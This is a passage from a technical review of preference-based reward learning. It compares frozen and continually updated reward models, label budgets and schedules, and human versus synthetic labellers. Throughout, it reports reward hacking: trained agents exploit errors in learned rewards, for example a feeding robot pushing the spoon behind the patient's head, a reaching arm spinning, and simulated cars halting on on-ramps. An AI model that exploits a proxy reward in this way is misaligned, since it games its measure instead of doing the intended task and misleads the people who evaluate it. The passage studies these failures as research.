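Labels on the new policy's behaviour would expose the error quickly. If each clip is simplified to a single state, only about ten of 5,000 random comparisons from the old data would set the overrated state against a different one. Under the new policy, exactly one of the two clips would show the overrated state in $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$ of comparisons, or 1,600 in 5,000. Suppose the overrated state is worth 0 and the alternative 1, while the model predicts 5 for the overrated state and 1 for the alternative. Each comparison in which the labeller prefers the alternative then adds about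 4 to the loss, compared with 0.31 for a correct model.

Another 64% of the new comparisons would show the overrated state on both sides, so the error would cancel and the comparisons would reveal nothing. An agent that spent all its time in that state would produce only these useless pairs, so its clips would need to be compared with something else. The fixed reference policy that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use provides such a comparison.

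Even a useful label does not show which of the two predicted rewards is wrong. Training can fit the label by lowering the predicted reward of the rejected clip or raising that of the preferred one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering the rejected one, because most known exploits come from rewards that are too high. They penalise any correction to the preferred episode, and any correction to either episode when the original reward already ranked the pair correctly. These penalties fade during training in case the original reward was too low instead.

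A reward that is too low is harder to find. If the reward model had underrated the state by 5, the agent would have avoided it, and labels on the agent's behaviour would hardly ever have shown it. The average error under the current policy would have stayed tiny while the agent missed the best behaviour available. To bound the agent's loss, the error has to be small under two policies, the one it learns and the one it should have learned:

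$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi^*) - \frac{\bar\varepsilon_{\hat\pi} + \bar\varepsilon_{\pi^*}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Labelling the current policy's behaviour takes care of $\bar\varepsilon_{\hat\pi}$. It reduces $\bar\varepsilon_{\pi^*}$ only if the agent explores enough to come across the better behaviour.

### Low training error and large regret

Fluri and colleagues prove that a reward model with low training error can still lead to a policy with large regret. They take a bad policy whose states and actions make up a very small share $p$ of the data, and raise the predicted reward there by enough, $b$, to make that policy the best one under the model. This adds only $pb$ to the average training error. If $p$ is small enough, the reward model passes any accuracy threshold a developer set in advance, but an agent that optimizes it fully will still adopt the bad policy.

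This failure requires data that barely cover some bad policy, a reward model flexible enough to represent the false reward, and an agent that finds that policy. This is also a worst-case result, which shows that a harmful reward model can fit the data but not that ordinary training will produce one.

A sufficiently low average error rules out large regret if the data include every state-action pair. If each pair makes up at least a share $m$ of the data and the average error is $\bar\varepsilon$, no single error can exceed $\bar\varepsilon/m$. But if the rarest pair makes up only 0.1% of the data, guaranteeing that every error is below 0.01 requires an average error below 0.00001. In a game with raw screen images as input, most possible screens never appear in the data, so the bound does not apply.

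The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) likewise traces the problem to optimization finding the largest errors. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows how hard it is to exclude such errors altogether. It calls a substitute reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the true one. When every policy is available, including those that choose actions at random, this is possible only if one of the two rewards is constant (leaving aside rewards that rank all policies identically). This standard is very strict because even a tiny drop in true return violates it, so a frozen model is safe in practice when its remaining errors are small or the agent cannot reach them.

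Collecting more labels doesn't necessarily help if some actions are still rarely compared. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, construct a problem with four actions in which a policy that maximizes the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. This can happen if, for example, an action worth 1 less than the best one appears in a single comparison, against the best. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If it wins, the best-fitting reward for that action is as high as the model allows, and the agent picks it. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.27, even if the other actions get a million labels.

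Their remedy is pessimism: lowering the predicted reward wherever the labels leave it uncertain. A policy trained this way on the same four-action problem loses an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) extend the approach to more general reward models. Their algorithm keeps every reward function that fits the labels almost as well as the best one, then looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. They prove that the algorithm can learn a policy about as good as any target policy that the data cover, even if the data cover little else.

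This supports freezing in principle, but good coverage can be hard to achieve when people judge whole stretches of behaviour. Suppose the target policy always takes an action that the recorded policy takes half of the time. At each step, the target's choice is only twice as common as in the data, but over 25 steps its exact sequence is $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, times as common. Zhan and colleagues prove that good step-by-step coverage is not enough in the worst case, and that some problems leave a loss that no number of comparisons removes. A reward with a simple structure, such as a weighted sum of a few known quantities, needs far less coverage. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) concludes from a similar analysis that coverage in realistic cases is probably too poor to expect to learn the best policy from a fixed dataset.

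These guarantees also assume that the reward model can represent the true reward. A model that lacks an important input can't do this, even with better coverage.

### High accuracy and poor policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) examines reward models that rely on features merely correlated with the labeller's preferences. The three simulated tasks were moving a robot arm's tip to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. The clips were whole episodes from an expert policy, with random actions mixed in at six rates from 0% to 100%, so they covered both good and bad behaviour. A synthetic labeller compared every pair among 324 episodes, giving 52,326 comparisons. The researchers then froze the reward model and trained agents on it for a million steps.

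In the table, the first number in each pair is for agents trained on the reward model and the second is for agents trained on the true reward. Each number is an average over three runs.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success rate | Predicted return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10%, 83% | 45.0, 3.4 | −42.7, −5.6 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60%, 99% | 277.2, 124.0 | −27.4, 128.9 |
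| Scratching | 92.8% | 1%, 97% | 16.6, 10.3 | −47.2, 248.4 |

The predicted returns rule out poor training as the explanation, because the reward models preferred the bad policies to the good ones.

The feeding robot moved its spoon towards the patient's mouth and then continued behind the head. In nearly all the training episodes, the spoon approached from the front. If $y$ is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, the rewards $-y$ and $-|y|$ are the same for all of those approaches and differ only behind the mouth. At $y = -0.2$, the reward $-y$ is $+0.2$, which is higher than the 0 for reaching the mouth, while the correct reward, $-|y|$, is $-0.2$.

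The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. High joint speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the reward model learned to give a small bonus for speed. The bonus hardly mattered at ordinary speeds, but by spinning much faster than in any training episode, the robot got more reward from it than it could have got by reaching the target.

Both explanations of failure apply here. The data contained too few clips that could separate the right rule from the wrong one, and the network learned the wrong one. The resulting errors are more systematic than the random rewards in the grid of McKinney and colleagues, so an ensemble would probably help less. Hand-written rewards can fail in the same way. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a traffic simulation in which the reward correlates well with the true reward under normal driving. The correlation breaks down under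 a policy that exploits the reward by making cars stop indefinitely on motorway on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do.

Test accuracy was also a poor way to choose between reward models. Tien and colleagues found that some with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. In the feeding task, they compared a reward model trained on perfect labels with one trained on labels that were wrong about 3% of the time. The model with noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training data (an EPIC distance of 0.136, against 0.165 for the model with perfect labels), but farther from it on the states that agents visited when they optimized the models (0.164 against 0.130).

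### Matching the remedy to the cause

More labels of the same kind raised test accuracy in all three tasks but improved the robot's performance in only one. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the feeding robot's success rate from 6% to 60%. The reaching robot only improved from 4% to 10%, and its true return got worse. The scratching robot's success rate stayed near zero.

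HalfCheetah was an easier task. With the largest dataset, the reward model gave 816 to the agent trained on the true reward and 191 to the agent trained on the model itself, so it ranked the two agents correctly and the second had simply trained badly. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives as an input. Many of the experiments on freezing use HalfCheetah, so they may make frozen models look safer than they would be on harder tasks.

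For the feeding robot, the obvious remedy is to add clips of the robot behind the patient's head. A labeller would rate these worse than feeding, which directly contradicts the rule $-y$. Online labelling should supply such clips automatically as soon as the agent moves there.

Tien and colleagues ran a preliminary test of this idea. They started with a reward model trained on the original comparisons. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten episodes from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the original episodes, and updated both the reward model and the policy. The reward model still had a very low test error, but the policy still performed poorly.

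This result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that continued labelling solves the problem. The old labels can't have outweighed the new ones, because under this procedure the new comparisons would outnumber the originals by at least three to one by the end. But the experiment was small, and the reward model and the policy each continued from their previous state. Either could have become stuck, and a fresh reward model trained on all the labels might have done better. Tien and colleagues still expect that collecting data in rounds may help with some of these failures.

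Penalising unfamiliar behaviour, a practical method related to pessimism, made performance even worse. A network was trained to tell the labelled data from the agent's behaviour, and its output was subtracted from the reward at four strengths. This penalty network was itself a frozen learned model, so the agent had a second set of errors to exploit.

Changing the reward model's inputs worked better, though the right change depended on the task. In the reaching task, the true reward depends on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the reward model also received joint angles and speeds. The agent did much better when these were removed, and it did worse the more of them remained. The same step didn't help in the feeding task, because the reward model needed the input that misled it, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

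In the scratching task, the reward model had all the necessary inputs but failed to combine them. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. Neither more data nor a larger network was enough for the model to learn this. Adding one input that indicated whether a scratch had just happened raised performance sharply.

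A missing input is the clearest example of a failure that online labelling can't fix. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the feeding robot's reward model, the robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4%. (The 97% is higher than the figure in the table, apparently because they used a larger network.) The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so only the reward model needed that input. Without it, the reward model gives the same reward to a full spoon and an empty one in the same place, so if a labeller kept marking down the empty spoons, retraining would lower the reward for the full ones too.

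Labellers can also give reasons for their choices. A comparison alone carries at most one bit of information, and any feature that differs between the clips might explain the choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds the labeller's reason for each choice and trains the reward model to match its representation of the behaviour to that reason. This significantly reduced the model's reliance on irrelevant features. A reason such as "it spilled the food" would still help little if the reward model's input contained no information about the food.

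## How many labels, when, and on which behaviour

Online labelling takes up people's time for as long as the agent learns, so the number and timing of labels matter. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels. With 700, the robots nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in all eight tasks. With 1,400, they slightly outperformed them, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to a high reward later, and so guided learning earlier.

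In Atari, the same team used up to 5,500 labels per run, from people or from a program. They estimated that 5,000 human labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for a run cost about $25. Labels were therefore affordable, at least for tasks that anyone can judge after playing the game for five minutes.

### Fewer labels in Atari

Ibarz and colleagues compared budgets of 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. They print scores for the two largest, from agents without demonstrations, next to the scores of the 2017 agents:

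| Game | 2018, 6,800 labels | 2018, 3,400 labels | 2017, 5,500 labels | 2017, 3,300 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

Of the twelve cuts in the table, five lowered the score, five left it unchanged and two raised it. The two increases are probably due to chance, since each score averages only a few runs. Sometimes poor exploration, rather than a shortage of labels, held an agent back. In Enduro, the 2017 agents rarely passed another car by random exploration, so their clips contained little for a labeller to prefer.

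With demonstrations, the effect of the label budget depended on the game. Agents needed very few synthetic labels in Pong, and Breakout and Seaquest showed no clear trend. In Enduro, where the expert played poorly, extra labels helped only the agents without demonstrations. Scores kept improving with more labels in Q\*bert, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The last three are the games in which new agents later failed when trained on a frozen reward model, so those models may still have had many errors when the labels ran out. But about 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation of the expert in seven of the nine games.

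### Labelling fastest at the start

Both teams collected labels quickly at first and then slowed down. The early labels give the agent a good reward model from the beginning, and some later labels are needed to keep the reward model up to date as the agent reaches new states. In Christiano and colleagues' schedule, which they call "label annealing", people answer about half as many questions per step each time the number of steps doubles. On the robot tasks, the rate after $T$ million steps was proportional to $2/(T+2)$.

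The full 2018 schedule began with 500 labels. The other 6,300 followed at a rate proportional to $5/(T+5)$ over 50 million steps. Ibarz and colleagues give this formula and the totals, and the rest is calculation. If $c$ is the initial rate per million steps, then

$$c\int_0^{50} \frac{5}{T+5}\,dT = 5c\ln 11 \approx 12c = 6{,}300,$$

so $c$ is about 525, or 53 labels per round of 100,000 steps. By the end, the rate has fallen to $53 \times 5/55 \approx 5$. Half of the 6,300 labels have arrived when $T + 5 = 5\sqrt{11}$, which is at 11.6 million steps.

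| Steps so far | Labels per round | Total labels so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 500 |
| 5 million | 26 | 2,300 |
| 11.6 million | 16 | 3,650 |
| 25 million | 9 | 5,200 |
| 50 million | 5 | 6,800 |

Ibarz and colleagues assume that a person gives 750 labels an hour. At that rate, the full budget of 6,800 labels takes about nine hours and the smallest budget about an hour and a half. Each label covers a pair of 25-step clips, so the full budget covers at most 340,000 steps, or 0.7% of the agent's experience.

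This schedule adds about 1,800 labels each time $T+5$ doubles. That suits an agent that changes quickly at first and slowly later, but it is poorly suited to catching a loophole the agent discovers late. An exploit that takes up 1% of play has about a 65% chance of appearing in the clips from the first round and about a 10% chance in the last. With an even rate of 13 labels per round, the chance would be about 22% in every round.

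In the *B-Pref* benchmark, Lee and colleagues gave agents the same total number of labels at an even, falling or rising rate. The first session had twice as many questions under the falling schedule as under the even one, and half as many under the rising schedule. Over ten runs per schedule, with a labeller who made no mistakes, neither the falling nor the rising schedule gave a big gain over the even one in most tasks.

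So moderate changes in timing seem to matter little. This is consistent with the poor results in 2017 from labels collected only at the start of training, because all three schedules included labels on the agent's later behaviour. They also varied the labelling rate less than the 2018 schedule, which began at about four times its average rate.

Researchers still collect labels more often early in training than later. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) does this so that the reward model's random initial weights have less influence on the agent. Its later sessions are further apart to give the agent time to adapt to each new reward model and produce more informative clips for the next session.

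The number of labels can understate how much of a person's time online labelling takes. For *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), one person made 1,000 usable comparisons of a simulated flight manoeuvre called a powerloop. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes, an average of about 210 labels an hour. At the Atari rate, the same number of labels would take an hour and 20 minutes, excluding any wait for the agent to train.

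The same paper suggests that how a reward model absorbs new labels also matters. With synthetic labels, its full method reached a best average return of 382, compared with 432 for agents trained on a hand-designed reward. Without the component that resets the ensemble of reward models, the method reached only 154. These are averages of three runs that varied widely, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result fits the suspicion that a reward model can get stuck when each round of training continues from the last, which might explain why repeated labelling did not fix the problem with Tien and colleagues' feeding robot.

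### Exploring first and recomputing old rewards

PEBBLE, the 2021 method of Lee and colleagues, makes two changes so that robots can learn from fewer labels. One is meant to make the first clips more varied. PEBBLE's agent explores for 10,000 steps before anyone labels anything. During this time its reward in state $s$ is

$$r(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert,$$

where $s^{k}$ is the $k$-th closest state among those the agent has already visited. If that state is at a distance of 2, the reward is 0.69. At a distance of 0.1, it is −2.3. The agent learns to go where it has rarely been, and the first labels cover more varied behaviour as a result. This goes some way towards fixing the narrowness of the early labels in the 2017 ablation, although Lee and colleagues didn't test whether such labels would be enough on their own.

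The other change is replay relabelling. Christiano and colleagues had used algorithms that learn only from fresh experience. These work well with a changing reward, but they need many interactions with the environment. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from a replay buffer. For each step it draws from the buffer, SAC moves its estimate of the action's value towards $r + \gamma V(s')$, where $r$ is the stored reward and $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state.

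Suppose the reward model gave a clumsy lunge 0.8 when it happened, but gives it 0.1 after training on new labels. If the stored reward stayed at 0.8, the agent would keep learning that lunging is good whenever it sampled that step. PEBBLE updates the reward model every 20,000 steps on these tasks, so without recomputing, an agent with 220,000 stored steps would have current rewards for at most 9% of them. Recomputing the stored rewards lets each new label change what the agent learns from all its stored steps. On the four-legged robot, recomputing helped a lot, and adding the exploration phase then improved both the speed of learning and the final performance.

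Lee and colleagues tried 400, 700 and 1,400 labels on three locomotion tasks. With 1,400, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method couldn't match its own RL algorithm trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 labels. Robot arms needed many more labels. Tasks such as opening a window took 2,500 to 10,000, and the most demanding took as many as 50,000. At 750 an hour, 50,000 labels would take 67 hours, so a synthetic labeller supplied them.

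Real people usually provide far fewer labels than simulated labellers do. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers made 400 comparisons of a robot arm opening a window, 20 at a time, over the first 200,000 steps. PEBBLE struggled with so few, while a method that learned a correction to a rough hand-written reward succeeded more often and learned faster.

People taught PEBBLE agents new tricks with few labels. The one-legged robot learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, whereas the 2017 work used about 900. In both cases, though, the researchers judged success by watching the result.

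In PEBBLE's other well-known demonstration, a walker exploited a hand-written reward by using only one leg. Nobody trained another walker on a frozen version of the learned reward that replaced the hand-written one, so the demonstration isn't evidence about frozen reward models.

### Recent clips or uncertain ones

With a replay buffer, clips no longer have to come from the agent's latest play, so researchers must also choose which behaviour to label. Usually, they picked the pairs about which the reward model was least certain, such as those on which several networks disagreed. In both *PEBBLE* and *B-Pref*, this beat random selection on the four-legged robot. It brought no extra gain on the easier walker and cheetah tasks, and Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit in Atari. Choosing clips to cover the buffer as evenly as possible was no better than random selection in *B-Pref*.

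Hu and colleagues argue that the uncertain clips often show behaviour that the current agent no longer produces. They illustrate this with an agent that crosses a square from one corner to the other and gets only eight labels. Random selection and selection by disagreement mostly picked paths outside the region that the current policy visited. Labels on those paths might improve the reward model as a whole, but they would do little for the agent's next update. (The error bound that Hu and colleagues derive likewise depends only on states the current policy visits.)

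To avoid labelling old clips, query-policy alignment (QPA) randomly selects clips for comparison from the agent's most recent episodes, usually the last ten. This brings labelling back to something like the 2017 arrangement, in which old clips weren't an issue. QPA also draws half of each training batch from recent experience and automatically cuts 20 pairs of shorter clips from each labelled pair.

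The table compares QPA with PEBBLE, which picked clips by disagreement. Each score is the average of five runs at the end of training. A synthetic labeller provided all the preference labels.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker-walk | 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
| Humanoid-stand | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
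| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |

On Walker-walk, QPA did better with 60 labels than PEBBLE did with 150. Much of the advantage seems to come from how QPA chooses clips, since adding only that part to PEBBLE considerably improved its performance on all three tasks where Hu and colleagues tried it. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. On Humanoid-stand with 10,000 labels, PEBBLE's scores had a standard deviation of 124, larger than the gap between the methods. On a door-unlocking task, the success rates were 80% and 74%, with standard deviations of about 38 points.

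Humanoid-stand also shows that good selection can't make up for too few labels, because both methods almost failed with 5,000. But the two budgets may also have differed in how long labelling lasted. The standard schedule for this task was 50 labels every 5,000 steps, so 10,000 labels lasted for a million steps. If the sessions stayed the same size, 5,000 labels ran out after 500,000 steps. The higher scores with 10,000 labels could then come partly from labelling for longer.

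Hu and colleagues also tested mixtures, drawing 20% or 50% of the clips from the whole replay buffer and the rest from recent episodes. Performance declined on the locomotion tasks. They conclude that using some questions for exploration can waste labels, because random clips from the buffer show highly rewarded behaviour only by chance.

That conclusion is limited because the whole buffer contains the agent's earlier behaviour, most of it presumably worse than what it does now. The experiment therefore shows a disadvantage of labelling old behaviour, but does not test whether labelling new behaviour would help. It also measures only the current agent's performance. A fresh agent trained on the finished reward model might need those labels on clumsy behaviour, as fresh agents seemed to in McKinney and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiments.

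### Blind spots of a single agent

Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) argue in *PB²* that labelling only the current agent's behaviour can trap the agent. It moves towards whatever the reward model already favours, so its clips become more alike and the labels provide less and less information about alternatives. If the best behaviour lies elsewhere, it will never appear in the clips to be labelled.

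Their method trains three agents on one shared reward model. One agent maximises the predicted reward. The other two also earn a bonus for visiting states that reveal which agent is acting, as long as their predicted return is at least 90% of the first agent's. The labeller then compares clips from all three.

In a simple navigation task, both methods started from the same four labels. After 20 labels, QPA's agent was still stuck in a poor region, while the other method's three agents had found a route to the best one. The next table gives average returns from another set of navigation runs, where higher is better.

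| Labels | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 |
| 6 | −141 | −285 | −156 |
| 8 | −179 | −235 | −196 |
| 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 |

PEBBLE, which can draw on older behaviour, did better than QPA until the tenth label, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found on robots. QPA's returns varied a lot across the five runs, so the ranking is uncertain. Recent clips are plausibly the best choice once the agent is behaving roughly as intended, but a bad one when a few early labels have taught it the wrong behaviour.

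On the robot tasks, PB² and QPA performed about equally with a perfect labeller, but PB² did better when the labeller answered at random about pairs of clips with nearly equal returns. When "nearly equal" meant within 10%, PB² reached about 750 on Walker-walk, QPA about 400 and PEBBLE about 350. Two recent clips of the same agent are often almost equally good, so many of this labeller's answers about them are random. Hu and colleagues had also noticed that if the pool of recent episodes is very small, the two clips in a pair tend to be too similar to be informative. *SENIOR* (2025) addresses this problem in robot manipulation by choosing pairs of clips with clearly different movements.

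Driss and colleagues also tried giving each of the three agents its own reward model from an ensemble, instead of a bonus for being different. This did about as well as QPA. The reward models had learned such similar rewards that the agents behaved alike, which is another reason not to rely on disagreement within an ensemble to find what the labels have missed.

### After the last label

In most of these experiments, the labels ran out before training ended. Judging by the size and spacing of the labelling sessions that Hu and colleagues list, the last label arrived after roughly 200,000 steps on Walker-walk, 300,000 on the four-legged robot and a million on Humanoid-stand. The same agent then kept learning from a frozen reward model.

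Hu and colleagues describe "stagnation" in these agents, rather than the collapse seen in the new agents in Atari. On the four-legged robot's walking and running tasks, QPA at first learned faster than an agent trained on the true reward, then stopped improving when the labels stopped. By the end it averaged 670 on walking and 496 on running, compared with 925 and 660 for the agent trained on the true reward.

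The reward model had probably learned to tell bad running from decent running, and decent from good, but had no labels on anything better. An agent at the limit of what the labels cover gets little guidance on how to improve further. In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues supplied more labels and spread them over all of training. QPA then often learned faster than the agent with the true reward, and it scored higher on the running task. This supports continued labelling, but the total number of labels also rose, so the timing may not explain all of the improvement. QPA also stops favouring recent experience in its training batches when the labels end, which could itself slow learning.

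One likely reason the agents stagnated and did not collapse is that they carried on from behaviour the labeller had just judged, while the Atari agents started from scratch. This is some evidence that a new agent's different path contributed to the Atari failures, but it is weak because the tasks differ so much.

In the locomotion tasks, the true reward depends mostly on speed and posture at each moment. These tasks don't hinge on discrete events such as grabbing a key or shooting a spider, so the agent can't exploit a slightly mistimed reward by repeatedly almost completing one. The reward model's design probably helped too. PEBBLE bounds the model's output between −1 and 1, and QPA builds on the same code. If good running already gets 0.9 per step, an exploit can get at most 1, which raises the discounted total from 90 to 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The Atari reward models had no such ceiling,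 so a loophole could yield many times more reward than playing the game as intended.

Training length may also matter. The frozen Atari runs lasted 50 million steps, and the robot runs were presumably far shorter. An agent that has stagnated after a million steps might still find a serious error after ten million. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' relearning test, for example, performance on the insulin task worsened only with much longer training.

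Some of these agents may also have been exploiting the reward model without anyone noticing. Hu and colleagues plot only the true return, which would look just as flat if the predicted return had kept rising.

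## Human labellers compared with synthetic ones

Most of the evidence on freezing comes from synthetic labellers, including the 2017 ablation, the Atari runs on frozen reward models and McKinney and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiments. The main exception is Singh and colleagues' work with a real robot arm. Tests on people are uncommon across the field. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a review which found that fewer than half of the algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested on people other than the researchers.

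Online labelling can correct an exploit only if the labels don't favour it. A synthetic labeller compares clips using the true reward, so it never ranks an exploit above real success. A human labeller has to recognise the exploit in a clip of less than two seconds, and has to want what the experimenter measures.

### Results with people in 2017 and 2018

Both early teams ran their full online method with hired labellers as well as with a program that produced synthetic labels. On the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. In Atari, 5,500 human labels usually did about as well as 5,500 synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels. Ibarz and colleagues also got similar results from people and the program in most games. The table lists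 the exceptions and the teams' explanations for them.

| Year | Task | Agents with human labels | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Ant | Better than with synthetic labels | Labellers preferred a robot that stood upright |
| 2017 | Enduro | Better than with the true reward | Labellers rewarded any progress towards passing a car |
| 2017 | Q*bert | Never beat the first level | Short clips may be confusing |
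| 2018 | Beamrider | Better than with synthetic labels | Probably helpful hints in the labels |
| 2018 | Breakout | Clearly worse | Labellers put hitting the ball before scoring |
| 2018 | Montezuma's Revenge | Clearly worse | Labellers punished deaths, and mistakes did more harm |
| 2018 | Pong | Clearly worse | Labellers put hitting the ball before scoring |

Each human result is a single run, compared with an average of three or five synthetic runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. One researcher labelled two of the 2017 robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short.

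Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons why people did slightly worse in Atari: mistakes, disagreements between contractors working on the same run, and an uneven pace of labelling. The contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet. If several of them worked on the same afternoon, many labels covered the same stage of the agent's learning, and later stages got few.

In the 2018 experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, people labelled new clips about every six hours. Between labelling sessions, the agent trained for twelve rounds, or 1.2 million steps, which is about 22 hours of play at normal speed. A run with human labels therefore received new labels about 40 times, whereas the synthetic labeller added some after every round. Ibarz and colleagues don't blame the delay for the poor results, but it gave the agent much longer to exploit each set of errors. Even so, they report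 lasting exploitation only with frozen feedback, which is mildly encouraging for online labelling with people.

### Mistakes

The contractors in 2018 mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the comparisons. To test the effect of such mistakes, Ibarz and colleagues made the synthetic labeller err at various rates. Error rates similar to the contractors' had little effect on performance in most games but significantly reduced it in Montezuma's Revenge.

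This may be because rewards are rare in that game. If 2% of clips show the agent scoring, then about 39 of 1,000 random comparisons contain exactly one scoring clip, and about 960 contain none and should be ties. A labeller who mistakenly picks a winner in 5% of those 960 adds 48 false preferences, more than the roughly 39 true ones.

In another study, the same error rates severely impaired online learning. *Residual Reward Models* tested an online method called Meta-Reward-Net on a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. The method succeeded 16% of the time when 10% of the synthetic labels were wrong, and 2.3% of the time when 15% were wrong. An agent with the true reward always succeeded. Learning a correction to a rough hand-written reward raised the success rates to 99% and 46%, so existing knowledge of the task can partly make up for labelling errors.

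These simulated mistakes are random, like the flipped answers in Lee and colleagues' benchmark. Collecting more labels helps against random mistakes because the correct answers still outnumber them. If labellers choose the better of two behaviours 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward that is $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ higher. But suppose an exploit looks so good that labellers prefer it to honest behaviour 70% of the time. The best-fitting reward model then gives the exploit a reward that is $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ higher, and ten times as many labels would only make that wrong estimate more precise.

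### Well-meant labels that taught the wrong thing

Random mistakes had little effect in Breakout and Pong, so they can't explain the poor results with human labellers in those games. Ibarz and colleagues attribute those results to reward shaping, which means rewarding steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. The contractors had no experience of reinforcement learning and were trying to help the agent.

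In Montezuma's Revenge, the human labellers punished the agent for dying, which the game's score doesn't do, and the agent became passive. The punishment seems sensible because an agent that dies can't collect keys. However, keys are so rare that much of the feedback was presumably about avoiding death, which the agent could do most safely by staying still.

In Breakout and Pong, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. The contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues expected such hints to help in games that are hard to explore, but the hints created what they call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

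Online labelling is poorly suited to correcting these faults because the reward model has learned roughly what the labellers taught it, and they will go on teaching it the same thing. The short clips make the problem worse. The contractors had to judge only what they could see in 1.7 seconds, and standing still for that long looks harmless, or even good next to a clip of the explorer falling to its death. Somebody who watched the agent for five minutes would see that it never went anywhere.

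Shaping worked well for Ant, perhaps because of the written instructions that Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors. The first priority was for the robot to stand upright. If both robots were upright, or neither was, the faster one won. Early in training, labellers therefore taught the robot to stand. Once it stood in nearly every clip, their labels began to reward speed. This is an advantage of labelling throughout training, since labels collected only at the start would have been mostly about standing. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus was less useful.

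The instructions for Breakout were to hit the ball with the paddle, break the blocks and keep the ball from falling, with no order of priority. An agent can keep earning reward for hitting the ball indefinitely. If the 2018 contractors worked from a similar guide, the guide was partly to blame, and rewriting it would have helped more than collecting more labels.

### When people and the true reward disagree

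Later work suggests that people often disagree with the true reward for good reasons, not out of carelessness. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), researchers familiar with the tasks labelled clips from fixed datasets of robot behaviour. Their choices often differed from those of a program that used the task's reward. In one maze, the person took the robot's heading into account and gave the right answer, while the program did not and gave the wrong one.

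The standard reward model performed poorly with the human labels. Agents trained on it scored an average of 20 in the mazes and 62 on the locomotion tasks, compared with 59 and 84 for agents with the true reward. A different network, which takes account of earlier moments in the clip and gives some moments more weight than others, raised the scores to 49 and 84 with the same labels. The labels therefore contained most of the necessary information, which the standard model failed to capture because it assumes that people add up a separate reward for every step.

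Synthetic labels aren't always easier to learn from than human ones. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports that one offline method did much worse with synthetic labels, and warns against treating the two as interchangeable.

Human labels can also be very poor. In two datasets of a simulated robot hand handling a pen, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that 60% and 55% of human preferences contradicted the true reward. Random guessing would contradict it about half the time, so the 60% probably includes some consistent disagreement about what counts as good. People can also be inconsistent with themselves. Ji and Chen found that live scores from 50 volunteers differed greatly for nearly identical moments.

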